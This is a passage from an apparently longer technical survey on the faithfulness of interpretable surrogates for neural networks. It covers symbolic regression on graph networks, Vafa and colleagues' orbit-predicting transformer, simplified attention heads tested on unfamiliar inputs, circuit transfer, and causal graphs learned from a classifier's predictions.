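| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles, r is the straight-line distance, and m₂ is the mass of the particle exerting the force. PySR chose the formula of length 18. It is an inverse-square law despite the r³, because Δx/r³ is 1/r² times Δx/r, and Δx/r only gives the direction. The formula of length 16 has twice the error but almost the same score, so PySR might have chosen it with a slightly different sample of data.

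The search also quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the correct formula combines two unknown functions, with a billion candidate formulas for each. Searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ pairs, while searching for them separately means considering only two billion formulas. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) made the separate search possible by training a network with one part for each function and then fitting a formula to each part.

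### A network built like a force law

They used a graph network, in which every particle is a node with a position, a velocity, a mass and a charge. It computes each particle's acceleration in three steps:

1. For every pair of particles, a small neural network (the message function) takes in the properties of both and outputs a list of numbers, called a message.
2. The graph network adds up all the messages arriving at a particle.
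3. Another small network (the node function) takes in that sum and the particle's own properties, and outputs its acceleration.

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. Each pair of particles has a force between them, the forces on a particle add up, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. However, the training data doesn't label the messages as forces. The only training targets are the correct accelerations, from simulations of four or eight particles under six different force laws.

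A message of 100 numbers can spread a force across all of them, so Cranmer and colleagues tried to make the messages sparse. One method was an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the message components to the training error and pushes most of them towards zero. Another was a bottleneck, which limits each message to two components in a two-dimensional world and three in a three-dimensional one.

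A short argument shows why a compact message should turn out to be a force. Ignore mass, and let N be the node function. If a particle has one neighbour, N has to turn the message e₁ into the force F₁. If it has two neighbours, N has to turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces:

```
N(e₁ + e₂) = F₁ + F₂ = N(e₁) + N(e₂)
```

Barring very strange functions, only linear functions have this property. If the message has as many components as the force, N can normally be inverted, so the message must be the force itself, perhaps rotated or stretched. This is why the selected formula in the table mixes Δx and Δy instead of using a single direction.

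Cranmer and colleagues checked this by fitting the strongest message components to the true forces for springs, charges and two gravity-like laws. The forces explained at most 3.6% of the variation in the messages of the standard network, which had 100 unrestricted components. With a bottleneck, they explained at least 94.7%. With the L1 penalty, they explained at least 97.7% for springs and the gravity-like laws but less than 1% for charges, so the penalty did not always produce readable messages.

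Symbolic regression on the messages then gave formulas such as these (rounded, and without small added constants):

```
Springs, 2D:                  (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r)
Inverse-square force, 3D:     m₂(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) / r³
Force that starts at r = 2:   r(0.19Δx + 0.15Δy) if r > 2, otherwise 0
```

All three have the form of the law in the simulation. Other attempts failed, especially with networks whose messages were not compact.

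Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four force laws and two message components for each. They recovered the right form, sometimes with a direction missing, for four of the eight components in the standard network, six with the L1 penalty, and all eight with a bottleneck. A new version, which prunes the least active message components during training, also recovered all eight.

Poor predictions do little to explain the standard network's failures. For charged particles, its average error was 18.2, slightly better than the bottleneck network's 19.1, but regression found the law in both of the bottleneck network's messages and not in either of the standard network's. Two networks can therefore predict about equally well even when only one has a part that corresponds to a force.

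Even when the method works, it can also be unclear whether the messages represent forces or accelerations. The gravitational force on particle 1 is proportional to m₁m₂, but the recovered formulas contain only m₂. Tan and colleagues explain that the message function can compute forces, with the node function dividing by m₁, or it can compute accelerations directly. Both arrangements predict the same acceleration for every input, so changing the particles can't distinguish them. That would require intervening inside the network to hold the message fixed while changing m₁. The predicted acceleration would change if the messages are forces, but not if they are accelerations.

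### The dark-matter formula

Rediscovering known laws is a good check on the method, and Cranmer and colleagues also applied it to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict the density of matter around a halo from the other halos nearby. They express this density as the overdensity δ, the amount by which the local density exceeds the average, divided by the average. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos.

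The graph network connected each halo to every other within about 150 million light years. With the L1 penalty, only one component of its messages carried any information. Symbolic regression on that component and on the node function gave

```
δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

e = sum over neighbours of  (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)
```

where M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass, dⱼ is the distance to that neighbour, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. Heavy neighbours count for more and distant ones for less, as one would expect. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that the researchers designed by hand.

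They then repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos, those with δ above 1, and the search produced a formula of the same form. The table gives the average errors of the network and the formula, measured against the simulation.

| | Training halos (δ up to 1) | Held-out halos (δ above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubles on dense halos, while the formula's hardly changes. This is an excellent result for a cosmologist because it suggests that the formula has captured something real about how matter clusters.

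But the formula fails to describe the network on these same halos. A faithful surrogate would have made about the same errors as the network. Cranmer and colleagues do not report how far apart the two sets of predictions were, but the errors give a lower bound. The network's average error is 0.142 and the formula's is 0.0892, so their predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average. On the training halos, the same subtraction gives a lower bound of only 0.018. Someone who used the formula to learn how the network handles dense halos would wrongly conclude that it handles them well.

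This resembles the promoter tree that Trepan extracted, which was sometimes right where its network was wrong. Here the mismatch is partly deliberate, because after finding the formula, Cranmer and colleagues refitted its constants to the simulation's true densities instead of to the network's outputs. Only the shape of the formula comes from the network, so this is not quite distillation. Refitting is sensible for predicting densities, but it removes some of the network's errors from what is supposed to be a copy of it.

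The held-out halos test the formula on a different distribution, but not under intervention. An interventional test would be easy to run, since both the network and the formula can make predictions for edited inputs. A tester could double the mass of one neighbour in the input, or move it further away, and compare how much the two predictions change.

### Replacing a component with its equation

SymTorch, software released by Tan and colleagues, automates this kind of distillation for networks written in PyTorch, a common programming library. It records the inputs and outputs of a chosen component, uses PySR to fit an equation to them, and can then replace the component with that equation. The rest of the network then relies on the equation's output, so errors that look small in isolation can grow.

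One of their tests used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. They randomly mixed its three variables into ten, then trained a network to undo the mixing, predict the rates of change in three dimensions, and mix them again. Replacing the middle part of the network with equations raised the mean squared error on test data from 8.2 to 15.7. Retraining the other parts around the equations lowered it to 12.7. All these errors are far below the variance of the data, about 8,600.

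That test data came from the same trajectory as the training data. On 200 trajectories with new starting points, the network broke down and the equations that replaced it did much better, as in the dark-matter case. The retrained version keeps the same equations, but the parts around them have changed, so it is a new model and its accuracy is not evidence about the original network.

The losses are easier to see in a language model. Tan and colleagues used a 28-layer version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Each layer contains an MLP block, which transforms 1,536 numbers into 1,536 others. That is far too many for symbolic regression, so they compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8, then fitted equations to predict the 8 from the 32. They measured the loss by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at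 each step. Lower perplexity is better, and the unaltered model's was 10.8. The table shows how much it rose when they treated the least sensitive layers in three ways.

| Layers treated | MLP replaced by equations | MLP kept, but compressed | MLP skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 58.7 | 40.8 |

Replacing the MLP with readable equations causes an increase of 0.44, while removing it altogether causes an increase of 0.57, so the equations preserve only about a fifth of what it contributed. Tan and colleagues conclude that the compression causes most of the damage and the equations add little, which fits the first few rows. In the last row, the equations do far better than the original MLPs under the same compression. That is good for the language model, but it also means the equations cannot be behaving much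 like the compressed MLPs.

The choice of layers matters. In the network's second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while compression with equations raised it by 1,982.

In *From GNNs to Symbolic Surrogates via Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Delay Prediction*, Marouani, Singh and colleagues (2025) took a neural network that predicts delays in communication networks and replaced every trainable part with equations, one block at a time. This reduced 20,094 trainable parameters to 267 constants and raised the mean squared error from 40.8 to 54.9. Replacing the early blocks added little error, and most of the increase came from the final ones. They measured error against the true delays, so the increase shows how much worse the predictions became but is a poor measure of how far the equations drifted from the network.

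Tan and colleagues also fitted equations to whole networks near a single case, and this time they tested fidelity on altered inputs. They made 500 new cases by adding random noise separately to each feature of the original, then compared the surrogate's output with the network's. This noise breaks the usual links between features, much as overwriting columns does. For a network that predicts Californian house prices, R² at five houses was between −0.18 and 0.81 for the equations and between −74 and −7 for LIME's linear models.

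The equations had an R² below zero at three of the five houses, which means they matched the network's output worse than a constant set to its average in the neighbourhood. They were much better than LIME, which may have done poorly because it was run with its default settings, but they still did not describe the network well.

### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

A graph network has something like Newton's laws built into its architecture. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network without that structure: a transformer, the type used in language models. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next position in a sequence. Each sequence gave the coordinates of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals. The transformer had 109 million parameters and was given no information about masses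 or forces.

The network predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using the geometry of ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a force. To find out whether the transformer was more like Kepler or Newton, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, training it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. In one experiment, they used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force vector at 1% of the positions. The transformer predicted the forces at the remaining positions poorly.

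In a larger experiment they fine-tuned it to output only the strength of the force, using about 10,000 systems of one sun and one planet. They then ran PySR on its outputs, with the two masses and the distance as inputs. They did this five times, each time on a different random sample of 1,000 outputs. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². PySR returned these:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
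| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

To check that the procedure could succeed, they ran it on an "oracle" with access to the true state (masses, positions and velocities). The oracle predicted the force in a new state from the two most similar states in the training data. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's outputs in all five samples.

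The five formulas give only limited support to Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples came from a single fine-tuned transformer, which is one fixed function, so its behaviour did not change between samples. Formulas 2, 3 and 5 don't involve distance. Whatever the masses, their values stay between 0.54 and 1, while the true forces in such systems can differ by a factor of more than a billion. More likely, no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r describes the transformer's outputs, and PySR returned whatever fitted each sample slightly better than the alternatives. Vafa and colleagues report no score for how well the five formulas match the transformer, so the formulas are weak evidence about what it computes. PySR did find Newton's law easily when it was present, so its failure to find it here is good evidence that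 the transformer does not compute that law.

The comparison with the oracle is also a little unfair to the transformer. The force depends on the planet's mass, which the oracle received directly. The transformer had only positions, which reveal very little about mass because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a sun. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled positions from every test system in the fine-tuning data, but the transformer still had to infer each system's scale from those. Their experiment on our own solar system avoids the problem because they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. The right answer then depends only on the planet's position relative to the sun, which the transformer had as input, and it still did badly.

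### The inductive bias probe

A single failed task could be bad luck, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data leave several open. If a transformer has come to represent solar systems by their physical state, it should easily learn new quantities that depend on that state. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, works as follows:

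1. Invent a quantity that is a simple function of the true state, such as a weighted sum of position, velocity and mass. Compute it for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the transformer on those 100 examples.
3. Record the copy's predictions on a fixed set of other inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 different invented quantities.
5. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the predictions are across the 100 copies.

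In symbols, with m_D for the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, the similarity of inputs x and x′ is

```
I(x, x′) = − average over D of ( m_D(x) − m_D(x′) )²
```

Vafa and colleagues compute the same number for an oracle that learns from the true state. The oracle should make nearly the same prediction for two planets in nearly the same state, whatever the invented quantity is, so its similarity for them is high. They then group pairs of inputs by the oracle's similarity and plot the transformer's average similarity for each group. If the transformer learned through the physical state, the points would fall on the diagonal.

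The orbit transformer's points were far from it. The transformer often gave similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar states.

Results from the same probe suggest what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues applied it to models trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. These models nearly always proposed legal moves, but they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had kept roughly what they needed to predict the next move and lost other facts about the board. Similarly, an orbit model could predict motion from the shape of each orbit without ever representing a force.

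The probe measures how well the transformer uses the physical state when it adapts to a new task, which differs from fidelity as this literature usually defines it. Fine-tuning changes the transformer's weights, so the outputs come from an altered model, and a poor result doesn't show how the original computed positions. Vafa and colleagues defend fine-tuning on the grounds that people use these models by adapting them to new tasks. In Othello, the models that did better on the probe also tended to do better at learning new facts about the board.

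### Building in more of the physics

Regression found Newton's law in graph networks but not in the transformer, a difference Tan and colleagues (2026) attribute to inductive bias. They argue that without the right constraints, a network may spread one physical relationship over many components, leaving no single component worth distilling. Their results with standard and bottleneck networks support this, because those networks differed mainly in the constraint on messages.

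The comparison between graph networks and the orbit transformer is much less controlled. The graph networks received the masses as inputs and learned to predict accelerations, which are forces divided by mass, whereas the transformer received positions and predicted positions. Either difference could explain much of the gap, and Tan and colleagues didn't retrain the transformer to test this.

Vafa and colleagues retrained the model on different data without changing its design. They used ten million systems of two bodies with similar masses, where each body's motion gives much more information about the other's mass. They also made the task easier by fine-tuning on two points from each trajectory and testing only on the rest of the same trajectories. Regression now gave F ∝ m₁/e^r, a force that grows with one mass and weakens with distance, but this is still the wrong law, and the probe's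 results were still poor. The team points out that Lemos and colleagues had recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data in 2023, using a graph network with Newton's laws of motion built into it.

Builders can also put the physical law into the training. Tan and colleagues trained a network to predict the temperature along a rod from only ten measurements, and penalised it whenever its output violated the heat equation. Distillation then gave sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t), where x is the position and t the time. This closely matches the exact solution, sin(3.142x)·e^(−1.974t), but it is hardly a discovery, because the heat equation was already in the training objective. The more of the law the builders put in, the less its recovery shows about what a network can find by itself. This matters less to someone who only wants a readable surrogate, because the constraint still leaves a component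 with a meaningful equation.

### When a fitted formula is a structural equation

Even a formula that fits perfectly may be wrong about interventions, and orbits provide a simple example. A planet of mass m moves at speed v in a circle of radius r around a sun of mass M. Two formulas give the force on it:

```
F = mv²/r          F = GMm/r²
```

G is the gravitational constant. The two formulas are always equal on a circular orbit, because gravity supplies the force needed to keep the planet on its circle. If GM = m = 1 and r = 2, for example, the planet's speed v satisfies v² = 0.5, and both formulas give 0.25.

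Now suppose that something kicks the planet so that v² becomes 1, while r is still 2. The formula mv²/r gives 0.5, and GMm/r² still gives 0.25. Gravity depends on where the planet is and not on how fast it moves, so the true force is 0.25. The other formula gives the force that would be needed to hold the planet on the circle at its new speed. No such force exists, and the planet leaves. (At this speed it escapes from the sun altogether.)

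Data from undisturbed circular orbits could not have shown which of the two formulas to trust, no matter how many orbits were included. PySR's preference for short formulas wouldn't help either, because both have length 5 when the inputs are m, r and v² and GM equals 1.

A fitted formula is a structural equation only if it stays correct when someone sets its inputs from outside, even in ways that break the usual relationships between them. GMm/r² meets this condition for the force on a planet, but mv²/r does not.

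A network trained on circular orbits, with r and v as inputs, might well compute mv²/r rather than Newton's law. That formula would then be the network's structural equation, and a surrogate that used Newton's law would be unfaithful to the network, however accurate the law is as physics. One query can distinguish the two formulas. At r = 2 and v² = 1, with m = GM = 1, mv²/r gives 0.5 and Newton's law gives 0.25. The network could also output another value, such as 0.375, because any weighted average of the two formulas is also exact on circular orbits.

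More varied training data help, but they don't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Most of the orbits that Vafa and colleagues simulated were ellipses, on which mv²/r is wrong. But another formula is exact on every undisturbed ellipse:

```
F = mv² / ( r(2 − r/a) )
```

where a is half the length of the ellipse. A transformer that has seen a long stretch of the orbit can estimate a from the planet's past positions. After a kick that estimate is out of date. In the example above, a is 2 before the kick, and the formula gives 0.5 afterwards, which is wrong again.

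This suggests a test that Vafa and colleagues did not run. The test would abruptly change a simulated planet's velocity halfway through a sequence, give the transformer a few positions from the new orbit, and have it predict the next ones. If the transformer uses the planet's current position and velocity, its predictions should follow the new orbit almost at once. If it fits a curve to the whole track, the positions from before the change should pull its predictions away from the new orbit.

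## Simplified transformers tested on unfamiliar inputs

On unfamiliar inputs, the dark-matter formula was accurate but not faithful to its network. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness directly by comparing their surrogates with the original models on shifted data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison for small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

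Each surrogate is a copy of the original transformer with one part simplified, rather than a separate model trained to imitate it. Researchers who study the inside of language models often simplify a part until they can understand it, then treat what they find as a description of the original.

### Matching brackets

The main task uses strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}. The 200,000 training strings use 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The transformer has two layers with one attention head each. Friedman and colleagues scored it on closing brackets that come at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket. Guessing among the 20 types would be right 5% of the time.

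The task has an exact solution based on depth, the number of brackets still open. After `( [ { }`, the depth is 2. The latest opening bracket that brought the depth to 2 is `[`, so the next closing bracket must be `]`. The trained transformer seems to use roughly this method, with the first layer computing the depth at each position and the second finding the latest opening bracket at the same depth.

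The test sets depend on a string's structure, which is its pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, ([])[] and {()}() have the same structure. Each test set has 20,000 strings:

- Seen structures: patterns from the training data with different bracket types. These strings are short, with a maximum length of 30.
- Unseen structures: new patterns within the training depth, divided into strings of length up to 32 and longer ones.
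- Greater depth: strings that go beyond the training depth, up to 20 levels.

The original model had perfect accuracy on familiar structures, nearly perfect accuracy on new ones, and about 75% accuracy on the deeper strings.

### Three ways to simplify attention

An attention head turns each position in the string into two lists of numbers, a query and a key. To decide how much position j should contribute to the current position, it multiplies the current query q by the key k_j, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights that sum to 1:

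```
weight on j = exp(q · k_j) / sum over all positions m of exp(q · k_m)
```

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways. The first two use keys and queries collected from 1,000 training strings.

1. Projection: find the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD). Keep the first few directions and discard the rest.
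2. Clustering: sort the keys into groups and the queries into groups, then replace each one with the centre of its nearest group.
3. One-hot attention: keep the keys and queries, but give all the weight to the position with the highest score. This needs no data.

They then measured how often the original and simplified models predicted the same bracket. They also compared the attention weights, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of weights P and Q with average M, it is

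```
JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),   KL(P ‖ M) = sum of P log₂(P / M)
```

The divergence is 0 when the weights are identical and 1 when the two models attend to entirely different positions.

### Where the models stopped agreeing

Projecting the transformer's 32-dimensional keys and queries onto four dimensions left nearly 100% of its predictions unchanged on structures seen in training. On unseen structures, the simplified model agreed with the original considerably less often, although the original still got almost everything right. Simplifying by clustering gave the same pattern. Someone who judged the original by either simplified model would underestimate how well it generalises.

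The simplified model with one-hot attention closely matched the original on both seen and unseen structures, but not on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who judged the original by it would therefore overestimate the original's accuracy on those strings.

Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh strings from the training distribution, and the results were almost identical to those on the long strings with unseen structures. Nearly all of the fresh strings had unseen structures too, because the number of possible structures grows so fast with length. Thirty brackets can form about 9.7 million structures if depth is unlimited. The projected model's observational fidelity was therefore already mediocre, and a test on ordinary held-out strings would have revealed this. The score near 100% came from an unusually easy set of short strings. The deeper strings are better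 evidence about out-of-distribution fidelity, because the training distribution never produces them.

Friedman and colleagues looked at the errors on those deeper strings, using a projection onto eight dimensions. The projected model did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. But it reproduced some of the original's mistakes at shallower depths, where both models tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low.

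### How one head can produce both errors

Errors of two levels suggest that the projection keeps the difference between odd and even depths but more easily loses finer differences, such as between depth 2 and depth 4. One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries separates odd depths from even ones, while the finer differences are weaker.

For example, suppose each key and query has two numbers. The first is 3 at even depths and −3 at odd depths. The second is 1 at depth 2, −1 at depth 4, and either 1 or −1 at odd depths. If all four kinds of key are equally common, the first number accounts for 90% of the variance, so projecting onto one dimension keeps the first number and drops the second.

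A query at depth 2 is (3, 1). Its score is 10 with an opening bracket at depth 2 and 8 with one at depth 4. Scores with brackets at odd depths are −8 or lower, so those brackets hardly matter. The table gives the weight on the correct bracket.

| Opening brackets at even depths | Original | Projected | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One at depth 2, one at depth 4 | 88% | 50% | 100% |
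| One at depth 2, ten at depth 4 | 42% | 9% | 100% |

In the first row, all three agree. In the second, the original still picks the right bracket, but the projected head can't distinguish the two. In the third, the original puts most of its weight on wrong brackets and may well predict the wrong type, while the one-hot head is still correct. A test set of only strings like the first row's would not reveal either problem.

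The third row is an example of a general limit on softmax. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest of n scores differ by at most δ, no position can receive a weight above exp(δ)/n. In the language model Gemma 2B, the average gap across heads was 5.69 on a code file of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the end of the file, a head with that gap can give any one token at most about 7% of its weight.

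They also trained a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items but only 53.8% with 1,024. In the bracket transformer, keys and queries are also less clearly separated for depths beyond 10 than for familiar depths. Friedman and colleagues found that some of its errors on deeper strings occurred because too much weight went to other positions, even though the correct bracket had the highest weight. One-hot attention removes only errors of this kind.

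One-hot attention can also make the original model look less accurate than it is. If a wrong item has the highest score, one-hot attention puts all the weight on it, while softmax leaves some on the right one. Veličković and colleagues warn that switching a trained transformer to one-hot attention can lower its accuracy for this reason.

### Missing data or weak features

There are two explanations for why projection and clustering lose what the original needs on new inputs, and they suggest different remedies.

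The simpler explanation is that the 1,000 training strings used to fit the simplification go no deeper than 10, so SVD can discard a direction that matters only for deeper strings. Plots of the keys and queries suggest that this happened to some extent. Adding deeper strings to the sample should then help, as long as the builder knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will matter.

The other explanation is that the feature was present in the sample but weak, like the second number in the invented example. SVD ranks directions by variance, and *Representation biases* (2025) questions whether variance is a good guide to how much a signal matters. A network can represent two features with very different strengths even when they play similar roles in its output. In an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping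 two components of a network's representation was enough for perfect accuracy on an easy feature, but accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. More data wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the feature might still account for little of the variance.

### Code in unfamiliar languages

The bracket task is artificial, so Friedman and colleagues also trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to predict the next character of computer code. The training data were about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The test sets contained new Java functions, more deeply nested Java functions, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

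They projected one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the three unseen languages. The difference was statistically significant however many dimensions they kept, although the test used averages from only three training runs.

The main comparison included only characters that the original model had predicted correctly, so every disagreement was an error introduced by the projection. This meant it could show only where a surrogate was less accurate than the original, not where it was more accurate. On characters that the original got wrong, agreement was lower overall, and the difference between Java and the other languages was generally smaller.

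The gap depended on what the transformer had to predict. It was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which can often be predicted from the nearby text. It was larger for closing brackets, and largest for names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one attention head by keeping 16 of 64 dimensions cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. That head appears to be part of an "induction head", a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying requires attention to one exact place, so small losses in the keys and queries matter more.

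More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, unlike the more deeply nested bracket strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next, so damage to one attention head matters less.

They found a similar contrast on SCAN, a dataset of instructions such as "turn thrice" that a model has to translate into commands. When the test combined a verb in new ways, the original model was about 99% accurate and the simplified models matched it as closely as they did on familiar instructions. When the test required longer outputs, the original was about 60% accurate and the simplified models matched it slightly less closely. Earlier work had found that transformers that generalise well represent the new verb much like the familiar ones. The new combinations may therefore produce keys and queries similar to those from familiar instructions, which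 would explain why a projection fitted to the familiar verbs still worked.

### How much carries over to large models

These experiments show that a simplification can match a transformer on one set of inputs and fail on another, although two tests found no such gap. The transformers were tiny, so the results don't show how often this happens in large language models. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one head at a time, and simplifying many parts at once might do more damage.

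Nobody appears to have repeated the bracket experiment directly on a large model, but a slightly earlier study comes close. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They found heads that attend to the letter of the correct answer and projected those heads' keys and queries onto three dimensions. The projection did not reduce performance with the usual labels A, B, C and D, and changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference.

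With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the projected heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the error in the probability given to the right letter). So the three dimensions captured something about a label's place in the list, but also something specific to A, B, C and D. The vastly smaller bracket transformer showed the same kind of gap, though each result covers only one narrow task.

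Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested a different simplification, called a circuit, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and on the much smaller GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly performs a given task. They intervened inside the network by keeping 5% of its connections and replacing the activations elsewhere with those from a different prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than replacing all the activations.

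They found circuits for several variants of each task and tested each circuit on the other variants. Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then has to identify the object in a given box. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

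Larger models did not clearly do better. Both circuits transferred in 3 of 10 pairs for GPT-2 Small and in 40 of 126 for the two larger models. Of the 136 pairs, 101 came from the task with the boxes, while all nine pairs from a task of completing repeated sequences transferred both ways. The overall rate therefore reflects the choice of tasks more than it reflects language models in general.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations in one layer with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They used the altered model's prediction error to derive an upper limit on the original's. The limit was informative for models as large as Llama-3-8B, but only in the sense that it was lower than the error from guessing every token with equal probability. It also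 holds only for text from the same distribution as the test sample, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs.

Engineers who compress attention to save memory report more encouraging results. In *RACE*, Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2026) used a sample of web text to choose which query and key dimensions to keep, then tested the compressed models on a range of other tasks. The models needed little or no retraining when they kept three quarters of the memory for keys and values. When they kept half, they needed a short round of retraining to recover much of their performance. *CARE* (2026) found that changing the text used to fit a similar compression of Llama-3.1-8B had only a modest average effect on accuracy.

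Both studies measured task performance rather than agreement with the original model. They also kept far more dimensions of each head than the three or four a person can plot and inspect, so their results give little reason to trust simplifications made for human inspection.

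## A causal graph learned from a classifier's predictions

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, proposed a surrogate that is a graph of which human-readable features may cause a classifier's output. A causal discovery algorithm learns the graph from a table of past predictions. Unlike the trees, equations and simplified transformers in the earlier cases, the graph does not compute an output, so a tester cannot run it beside the original.

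Each row of the table describes one image. It contains features that people have recorded, such as a bird's size and eye colour, and the label the classifier gave. The pixels are left out. Sani and colleagues assume that images and predictions arise like this, with some features also affecting others:

```
true label Y  →  features Z  →  pixels X  →  output Ŷ
```

When a disease produces fluid around the lung and a classifier makes its prediction from an X-ray showing that fluid, the fluid is an effect of the disease but a cause of the prediction. The table therefore has to contain the classifier's output, not the true label. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* makes the same distinction, stating that the input always causes the prediction but rarely causes the true label.

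No one can list every feature that affects a classifier's output. If lighting affects the output but no one recorded it, for example, any feature correlated with lighting will also be correlated with the output. Sani and colleagues therefore use FCI (Fast Causal Inference), an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes.

### How the algorithm works

FCI relies on tests of conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one of the two doesn't help to predict the other. The algorithm works roughly like this:

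1. Draw an edge between every pair of variables.
2. Test each pair for independence, first outright and then given various sets of other recorded variables. If any test finds the pair independent, delete the edge.
3. Find every trio A – B – C in which A and C have no edge between them. If the test that separated A from C did not hold B fixed, put an arrowhead at B on both edges. An arrowhead at B means that B does not cause the variable at the other end.
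4. Test some pairs again with other sets of variables, because hidden causes can leave edges that step 2 misses. (Tetrad's *FCI*, the manual page for the software that Sani and colleagues used, lists this as a separate stage.) Then redo step 3.
5. Use further rules to settle the remaining ends of edges, and put a circle wherever the data leave the answer open.

Step 3 works because A and C would be associated through B if B caused either of them. So if A and C are unrelated even though both are related to B, B can't be a cause of either.

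Like Moreira and colleagues, Sani and colleagues rule out arrows from the output to the features, so every edge between a feature and the output has an arrowhead at the output. The finished graph is called a partial ancestral graph, and its edges have these meanings:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z causes the output, perhaps through other variables |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z does not cause the output, but they share a hidden common cause |
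| Z ∘→ Ŷ | Z causes the output, or they share a hidden common cause, or both |
| No edge | Z and the output are independent given some set of recorded variables |

The older PC algorithm assumes there are no hidden common causes. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) also prefers FCI to PC because hidden causes can create false edges. But a ↔ edge doesn't identify the hidden cause. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), reconstructing hidden variables requires extra information about how they influence the measured ones.

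### Bars, circles and triangles

Sani and colleagues first tried the method on artificial images whose causal structure they knew. Each image could contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, a circle and a triangle. A positive true label made both kinds of bar more likely, and vertical bars made horizontal bars more likely. Triangles were more common in images with a horizontal bar or a circle.

The classifier was a neural network that detected the shapes, followed by a logistic regression that predicted the label from them. The regression's coefficients confirmed that the output depended only on the two bars. The classifier was 77.89% accurate on 20,000 images.

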